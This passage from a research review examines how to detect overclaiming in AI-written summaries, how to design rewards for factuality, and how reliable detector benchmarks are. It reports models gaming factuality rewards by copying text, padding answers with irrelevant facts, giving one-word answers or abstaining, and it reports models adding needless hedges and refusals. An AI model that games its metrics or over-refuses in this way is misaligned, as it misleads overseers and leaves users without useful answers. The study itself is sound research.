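Reading full papers is slow, so the researchers had first tried to automate the check. For each paper, one model compiled an "evidence sheet" with the method, the setup and every reported result, but without the authors' interpretations. A second model compared all 482 claims in the original paragraphs with these sheets. It labelled 52% supported, 5% overstated or contradicted, 15% interpretations and 28% not covered by the sheet.

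Two other doctoral students then labelled 40 of the claims. Both agreed with the judge on nine of its 12 "supported" labels, but on none of its 12 "overstated" or "contradicted" labels. With only 12 labels, the true agreement rate could be up to about 26%, but even at that rate the judge would be useless for detecting overstatement.

These students had the same evidence sheet as the judge, so missing information can't explain the disagreement. The judge was misapplying the label. Separately, the sheet didn't cover 28% of the claims, so those couldn't be settled from it, and a summary of a paper's results can omit the detail that justifies a conclusion.

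The failed judge's labels would have misled the researchers. It labeled 30% of the claims that GPT-6-astra retracted in response to a reviewer's likely concerns as supported and only 7% as overstated or contradicted, which would suggest that the model retracted sound claims more often than unsound ones. But the two readers of the full papers agreed that 18 changes were retractions, and none of these involved a claim they both considered supported. Eight involved claims that were overstated or contradicted.

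### AI reviewers and human readers

To find out who benefits from the extra caution, Liao and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash act as reviewers and score paragraphs from 1 to 10. For all four models whose revisions they scored, versions that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns scored 0.69 to 1.29 points higher overall than versions that were only polished.

Those versions differed in many ways, so the researchers had Grok 4.7 delete only the ungrounded qualifications. Overall scores fell by 0.82 points and soundness scores by 1.12. Part of the drop may be due to lost content, because trimming removed about a fifth of the words. But the overall score still fell by 0.41 where trimming removed less than 15%. The reviewers seem to have rewarded the qualifications themselves, although most of the ones people checked were redundant.

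A score that counts only overclaiming can mislead because it misses any increase in excessive caution. For GPT-6-astra, reviewers' written complaints about overclaiming fell from 0.73 to 0.31 per review, while their complaints about excessive caution rose from 0.05 to 0.26.

Four doctoral students in computer science read GPT-6-astra's versions of 20 paragraphs, each seeing only one version of any paragraph. They rated the more cautious versions lower for ease of reading (5.05 against 5.75 out of 7) and higher for effort (3.60 against 2.55). They also thought the authors sounded less certain (3.38 against 4.35 out of 5). Lower certainty isn't necessarily a fault, since some of the original claims were overstated, but the extra effort is a drawback. The students answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the test was too easy to detect any loss of understanding.

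Four readers are too few to represent readers in general, and all the paragraphs came from English-language computer science papers. The result is still a good reason not to use an AI reviewer's score, or a count of overclaims, as the only training target. A model trained that way could learn to add "these results alone do not establish" to everything it writes.

### Rewards for saying only what is supported

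Researchers have trained models on related scores, mostly for factuality or faithfulness. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If the score is the share of claims that are supported, the model can raise it by becoming more accurate or by leaving out claims that might be unsupported.

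Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, trained two small models with a reward of 1 if every sentence in an answer had support and 0 otherwise. For Qwen3-4B, the share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 41%, but the answers covered less of a checklist of points that a good answer should include. Its coverage score fell from 0.46 to 0.33, and the second model's fell from 0.36 to 0.16. When only coverage was rewarded, Qwen3-4B's coverage score rose to 0.55, but its share of fully supported answers fell to 10%. Combining both rewards with a small bonus for relevance improved both measures, but raised the share of fully supported answers only to 27%.

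Models can also raise their accuracy by adding correct facts that don't answer the question. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was asked who Leon Wildes is. Its answer identified him as an immigration attorney, included a note that it had few details, and gave many correct facts about immigration law. When the researchers rewarded only the share of supported claims, that share rose from 45% to 70%. The number of supported claims rose too, so the model didn't improve merely by making fewer claims. But a judge preferred its answers to the untrained model's only 43.5% of the time, partly because some of the facts were irrelevant. Adding a reward for relevance and quality raised this to 54.4% and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

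Another shortcut is copying, which Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied in answers based on retrieved passages. On one collection, human annotators had found 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves to be unsupported, compared with 1.9% of those they copied. If *s* is the share of a model's own sentences that have support, *k* the same share for copied sentences, and *ρ* the proportion of sentences it copies, then

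reward = *s* + *ρ* × (*k* − *s*)

With these figures, a model could raise its score from 87.8% to 98.1% by copying everything instead of nothing, without getting any better at drawing conclusions. This is roughly what happened to Qwen3.5-9B. Its reward rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, while its answers shrank from 74 words to 14 and contained the expected facts less often (down from 45.5% to 27.6%). A penalty for copying made it decline to answer 64.5% of the questions.

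One training method gives credit only for supported sentences that the model writes in its own words and that add information beyond what is in the question. Averaged over five collections, the error rate in sentences Qwen3.5-9B wrote in its own words fell from 4.7% to 2.9%, while the number of such sentences that were supported rose from 2.2 to 3.0 per answer. Human annotators confirmed a similar improvement in another model. The trained models also refused less often, including on questions the passages couldn't answer, where a refusal would have been better.

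### Learning to say "I don't know"

Abstaining is the most extreme form of caution, and its reward is difficult to set. *KARL* (2026) analyses a common training method that compares each answer with the others in its group. Suppose a model tries a hard question eight times, gives seven wrong answers and says "I don't know" once. Because the method rescales the rewards, abstaining scores about 2.6 standard deviations above the group's average, whether it earns slightly more than a wrong answer or much more. Hard questions therefore push the model strongly towards abstaining even when the bonus is tiny. With a plain right-or-wrong reward, abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer, and the model stops abstaining.

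Models trained to abstain can still do so selectively. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, gave a reward of 1 only if a checker found no contradiction between an answer and retrieved documents. In biographies, Qwen3-8B's correct claims barely changed (from 8.8 to 8.6 per answer), while its other claims fell from about 21 to 5. On short factual questions from the PopQA collection, the trained model declined to answer 55.2%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Its correct answers fell only slightly, from about 20% of all questions to 18%. This is the best evidence that such training can remove errors without removing much else, although the result depended on a penalty that kept the model close to its original behaviour. When the penalty was too weak, the answers became short and uninformative.

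However, that reward would do little to prevent inferential overreach, because it penalizes only contradictions. "Missed appointments fell because the clinic sent reminders" would receive the full reward if the documents never discussed the cause.

Independent tests have been less encouraging. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained one 8-billion-parameter model with five published methods. None made the model significantly better overall, apart from one small gain and one artefact. The artefact came from a method that taught the model to give one-word answers. The retrained model had the highest share of supported claims in biographies, 37% against 35% for the original model, but averaged only 0.4 supported claims per biography, compared with 12.0. Another method raised accuracy on attempted questions from 18.1% to 21.5%, but only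 because the model declined more questions. Correct answers fell slightly as a share of all questions.

The retraining used smaller budgets than the original papers, so it may underrate the methods. Results also vary between models. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used a score that combines the share of supported claims with their number. A factuality reward left Qwen3-8B almost unchanged (65.2 against 65.6) but raised Llama-3.1-8B from 61.5 to 68.0. Training the models to abstain cut these scores to 30.2 and 24.2. Teaching models to mark each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable, and to base the answer on the reliable steps, worked better and raised Qwen3-8B's score to 70.6.

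### Measuring both errors

Most of these studies measure how much an answer includes as well as how accurate it is. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, defines a good answer by precision (the share of its claims that are true) and recall (the share of the relevant facts that it includes). Recall is low when a model says too little. But it can stay high when a model hedges needlessly, because a text can include every relevant fact and still weaken each one with "may".

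A scoring guide for overclaims in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) treats hedges as part of a claim, so evidence of exceptions doesn't count against a claim that something "often" happens. That is sensible, but a model could get the best score by hedging its claims so heavily that no evidence could contradict them.

A fairer test would report two rates:

- **Overreach:** the share of a text's claims that are stronger than the evidence allows.
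- **Needless caution:** the share of supported claims that the text weakens, withdraws or leaves out.

Suppose two editors revise the earlier 20-claim summary of the breast-cancer trial, in which only the conclusion lacked support. One corrects only the conclusion, and the other adds "may" to all 20 claims, including the number of women enrolled. Both summaries could have an overreach rate of zero, so measuring overreach alone could miss the difference between them. The needless caution rate is zero for the first summary and 100% for the second.

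Some training research already penalises both errors. *HARVE* (2026) tests models that score answers to legal questions. Its faulty examples include 100 answers stripped of hedges such as "likely" and 100 in which disclaimers replace the answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models to state their confidence, and adds to the usual reward for correct answers a Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). If a claim has probability *p* and the model states confidence *q*, the expected penalty is

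(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The expected penalty is lowest when the model's stated confidence, *q*, equals the probability that the claim is correct, *p*. For example, if the claim that treatment A is better than comparator B has a probability of about 78%, the expected penalty is 0.22 for stating certainty, 0.25 for stating 50% and 0.17 for stating 78%. The method therefore penalizes both overconfidence and excessive doubt. However, it needs training questions with known answers, and it measures confidence but not whether a claim is too broad.

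A practical way to start measuring needless caution in research summaries would be to collect claims that experts have checked against the full papers and found supported, then ask a model to revise them for accuracy. The share of claims it softened would be the rate of needless caution. The defensive writing study can't be used to estimate this rate, because both readers agreed that a claim was supported in only four of the 48 changes they examined, and most of the sample came from claims already marked as retracted.

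## How can one tell whether a detector works?

A detector's score measures its agreement with a set of labels, so the score is only as trustworthy as those labels. Unsupported conclusions are especially hard to label because annotators have to decide how much a source supports, often for a whole summary at once.

### Labels that overlook single errors

Most summarisation benchmarks adopt the strict rule, under which one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but they record only one label per summary. *Averaging Bias* tests whether those labels follow the rule. Five open language models judged each sentence in four benchmarks, scoring it 1 if faithful and 0 if unfaithful. The researchers then scored each summary in two ways, by its lowest sentence score, as the strict rule requires, and by the average of its sentence scores.

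The table shows how well each number correlated with the benchmark's labels when Qwen3-32B, the largest model, was the judge. The last column comes from a manual review of sentences that all five judges had flagged in summaries labelled faithful.

| Benchmark | Lowest score | Average score | Judges for which the average did better | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
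| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 24 of 27 (89%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 10 (50%) |

The paper attributes this pattern to annotators forming an overall impression and accepting summaries that are mostly right. But annotators who apply the strict rule and miss some errors would produce the same pattern, since a summary with three bad sentences gives them three chances to notice an error.

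The judges' mistakes could also produce it, because a single false alarm lowers the lowest score to 0 but barely changes the average. The researchers calculated a limit on how often a judge could be wrong before this became a problem, and they report that every judge was safely below it. On AggreFact-CNN, however, the limit is 17.5%, and the upper ends of the confidence intervals for the judges' error rates are between 22% and 26%.

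The two clearest results have other weaknesses. HaluEval treats existing news summaries as faithful and uses ChatGPT to write unfaithful ones, so it has no annotator labels to average. In AggreFact-Other, 54% of the sentences the researchers checked by hand were fragments or too unclear to label.

The manual review is better evidence that the labels contain errors, whatever the cause, though the annotator was given only the flagged sentences, which revealed the judges' verdict. Some of the confirmed errors were stray web text, such as "CLICK HERE for all the latest Manchester United news", but others clearly claimed more than the source supported. In a smaller check of single sentences that people had labelled faithful, one stated that a city will provide land for housing, when the source reported only a recommendation to approve the terms. Another described a resolution as passing with unanimous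 support, although the record said only "the ayes have it".

If annotators accept summaries that contain an overreaching conclusion, their labels can favor a lax detector over a better one. Suppose a benchmark has 60 sound summaries, 20 with one overreaching conclusion each, and 20 with errors throughout, and its annotators reject only the 20 with errors throughout. A detector that flags only those 20 matches all the labels. A better detector that also flags the summaries with overreaching conclusions matches only 80% of the labels, and half of its flags count as false alarms.

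Something similar may have happened with RAGTruth, one of the benchmarks in Bouke's comparison of verifiers. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when annotators rechecked 408 RAGTruth answers, the number of passages marked as hallucinations rose from 86 to 865. By the new labels, Vectara's detector had no false positives but caught only 27% of the faulty answers. Yu and colleagues' detector caught 72%, and 85% of its flags were right.

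They then relabelled a larger set of 2,675 answers and found about 1.7 times as many cases of hallucination as the original annotators had. This set is weaker evidence for their detector because they used a language model to help choose which labels to review and made the final decisions themselves.

### Audits of single claims

Labels for single claims should be more reliable, since annotators have less to read. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) audited 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks, 11 of which belong to LLM-AggreFact, a widely used collection. They had already discarded about 42% of their initial sample because a language model flagged the claims as ambiguous or impossible to check as written. One example was "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't specify what "this" is.

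Four large models judged the remaining claims. Two people then reviewed each of the 344 cases where a model had disagreed with the label and given a well-argued reason. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of all the claims) and 159 ambiguous claims (9.1%). These are minimums, because nobody reviewed the labels that all four models accepted. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) had earlier found at least 6% of the labels in the AggreFact benchmark to be wrong, by checking cases where GPT-4 disagreed with them.

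Incomplete context caused 38% of the ambiguities, unclear language 30%, and a need for outside knowledge 20%, as when annotators had to know that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. FaithBench keeps borderline items and gives them grey labels, whereas Seo and colleagues moved them to a separate set.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous claims moved MiniCheck from second to fifth among nine detectors and OpenAI's o1 from third to second. However, the cleaning may have favoured large language models, because the researchers changed a label only after a large model had flagged it as wrong. They left the four models that flagged labels out of the ranking, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them and may produce similar verdicts.

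Judging from the totals, most corrections changed "not attributable" to "attributable", so these labels were more often too strict than too lenient. The manual review in *Averaging Bias* covered only texts labelled faithful, so it could find only labels that were too lenient. A developer therefore can't fix a benchmark by assuming that its wrong labels are all too strict or all too lenient.

Detectors can look much better than they are when a language model, rather than human annotators, labels the test data. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, scored the same detectors against both kinds of label. A language-model judge given a few worked examples had an F1 of 0.93 against the model labels but only 0.69 against the human labels. RIGOURATE's overstatement scores also come from a model, so they carry the same risk.

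The scoring rule matters too when a detector highlights the faulty words, because people disagree about where an error begins and ends. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, treated one annotator's highlights as a detector's output and compared them with everything the other annotators had marked. The score was 0.07 if the boundaries had to match exactly, 0.57 if partial overlap earned partial credit, and 0.75 if a highlight only had to lie inside a marked passage. Under that last rule, a detector could get a perfect score by highlighting one character in each marked passage.

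### Matched pairs, planted errors and natural errors

Even with perfect labels, a test can mislead if its errors are unlike the ones a detector will meet in practice. Developers have three main options:

- **Matched pairs** are two versions of a text that differ only in the overreach, as the 60 spin abstracts are meant to. A detector can't tell them apart by topic, although the rewriting may leave other clues.
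- **Planted errors** are mistakes that someone adds to an ordinary text, like the six claims widened to test SCIENTIST CREW. The tester knows where every error is, but may add only obvious ones.
- **Natural errors** are mistakes that models or people made without being asked to. They are the most realistic, but someone has to find them first.

Belikova and Rykov warn that a detector that works on artificial errors won't necessarily work on natural ones. *HalOmi* (2023) reached a similar conclusion about machine translation.

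Detectors can score much higher on errors written on request than on natural ones, as Chen and colleagues' results show. HaluEval's question-answering section pairs each correct answer with a wrong one that ChatGPT was asked to write, so the two form a loosely matched pair. A small model trained on these pairs had an F1 of 0.996. The same model trained and tested on natural errors scored 0.67 on RAGTruth and 0.66 on TRIVIA+, the researchers' own benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a judge without training for this task, scored 0.83 on HaluEval, 0.62 on RAGTruth and 0.69 on TRIVIA+.

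Part of this drop comes from the F1 score, which tends to be lower when errors are rarer. Half of HaluEval's answers are wrong, compared with 35% in TRIVIA+. Balanced accuracy doesn't have this problem. Calculated from the published figures, it falls from 99.6% on HaluEval to about 74% on TRIVIA+ for the trained model, but only from about 82% to 76% for the untrained judge. The trained model had probably learned to recognise how ChatGPT writes a deliberately wrong answer, which doesn't help it detect accidental mistakes.

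A detector trained on planted errors can still find natural ones. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert errors into human peer reviews of machine-learning papers. They defined an error as any claim about the paper that the paper didn't support. They trained Qwen3-32B on altered reviews from the ICLR conference and tested it on reviews from another conference, NeurIPS. One test used altered reviews, and the other used 1,161 unaltered reviews in which two experts had found 20 errors without seeing the detector's output.

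| | Altered reviews | Real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with an error | about 50% | 1.7% |
| Faulty reviews caught | 85% | 100% (20 of 20) |
| Sound reviews flagged | about 13% | 22% |
| Flags that were right | 87% | 7% (20 of 272) |

The detector found all 20 natural errors, although with so few cases its true sensitivity could be as low as 83%. Its false-alarm rate was considerably higher on real reviews, partly because reviewers sometimes repeat an exaggerated claim from the paper and the detector treats the exaggeration as the reviewer's own. The experts may also have missed some errors, in which case a few of the apparent false alarms were correct. But that is unlikely to explain most of them, because the researchers confirmed only 11 of the 200 flags they inspected from a larger set of real reviews.

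SCIENTIST CREW's auditor had the opposite result, catching every planted claim but missing some natural ones. Both samples of natural errors are too small to show how well a detector's performance on planted errors predicts its performance on natural ones.

Neither Lin and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report how well detectors find overreach in particular, and an overall score can hide a weakness in finding it. When Lin and colleagues asked untrained models to name the type of error in a faulty sentence, the F1 was 0.55 to 0.73 for wrong numbers but only 0.04 to 0.15 for hyperbole. Training raised the best model's F1 for hyperbole to 0.89, but only on planted examples.

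### Moving to a new field

A detector that works in one field may be useless in another. Four existing verifiers, including the free version of Vectara's HHEM, were right about only 51% or 52% of the altered NeurIPS reviews, where guessing would score 50%. HHEM did somewhat better on single sentences, at 64%. Peer reviews are hard for such tools because they mix factual claims with opinions that no paper could support. The evidence is also spread across a long paper, and the verifiers received only the excerpts that a search program selected.

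The trained detectors transferred well between conferences. Qwen3-32B had an F1 of 0.90 on ICLR reviews after training on NeurIPS reviews, and 0.86 in the other direction. This is a mild test, since both conferences publish machine-learning papers and the same procedure had planted the errors in both sets. In a harder test, on spin detection, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse on abstracts from other medical fields than on the cancer abstracts, although differences in the rewriting may be part of the reason.

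Detectors can do worse on longer sources even within one benchmark. On TRIVIA+, the untrained judge's F1 was 0.71 for sources under 1,000 characters and 0.62 for those over 5,000. The trained model's F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.50. Many research papers are far longer than 5,000 characters, so a test on short passages may overstate how well a detector would handle them.

### When overreach is rare

Many test sets contain about as many bad items as good ones, but ordinary text may contain far fewer bad ones. Suppose a report has 1,000 sentences, 5% of which state unsupported conclusions as fact, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

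1. Of the 50 overreaching sentences, it flags 45 and misses 5.
2. Of the 950 sound sentences, it wrongly flags 10%, or 95.
3. It therefore raises 140 flags, of which 45 are right (32%).

The next table keeps the same detector and changes only how common overreach is.

| Sentences that overreach | Flags per 1,000 sentences | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 90% |
| 20% | 260 | 69% |
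| 5% | 140 | 32% |
| 1% | 108 | 8% |

When overreach is rare, reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few errors. In the 5% case, perfect sensitivity would raise the share of flags that are correct from 32% to only 34%, while a specificity of 99% would raise it to 83%.

This detector would still be useful for screening. An editor could read 140 sentences instead of 1,000 and find 45 of the 50 problems. It would work poorly without an editor's review, because a program that automatically softened every flagged sentence would weaken 95 sound claims to fix 45 bad ones. GPT-6-astra sometimes added needless caution of this kind when revising papers.

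A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If another detector with the same error rates examined the 140 flagged sentences and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, about 50 flags would remain, and 81% of them would be right. Real detectors often make the same mistakes, so the actual gain would probably be smaller. The second check would also miss some of the overreach that the first caught.

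Lin and colleagues suggest this arrangement for peer reviews, with their detector as the screen and a person or a stronger model making the final decision. Claude Opus 4.7 alone caught 17 of the 20 natural errors, with about three false alarms. Using it as the second check would save money because it would read 272 reviews instead of 1,161, but it would probably still miss the other three errors. A person would be more likely to find them, but would have to check 272 reviews against their papers.

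Base rates also matter to anyone using a detector to estimate how common overreach is. In the example, the detector flags 14% of sentences although only 5% overreach. If its error rates are known, one can correct for this:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 5%. But the correction depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. Suppose that rate is 13% on planted errors and 22% on real text, roughly as it was for the peer-review detector. With the same sensitivity and the same 5% of overreaching sentences, the detector would flag 25.4% of the real text. Correcting with the 13% from the planted test would give an estimate of 16%, more than three times the true share. Comparing two language models this way is also risky, because *Verify with Caution* (2025) found that factuality metrics misestimate the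 accuracy of different systems inconsistently.

Measuring a detector's error rates on real text takes a lot of work, particularly measuring its sensitivity. Reading the flagged sentences shows how many flags are right, but not how many errors the detector missed. In the example, only five of the 860 unflagged sentences overreach, so a random sample of 200 would include about one on average.
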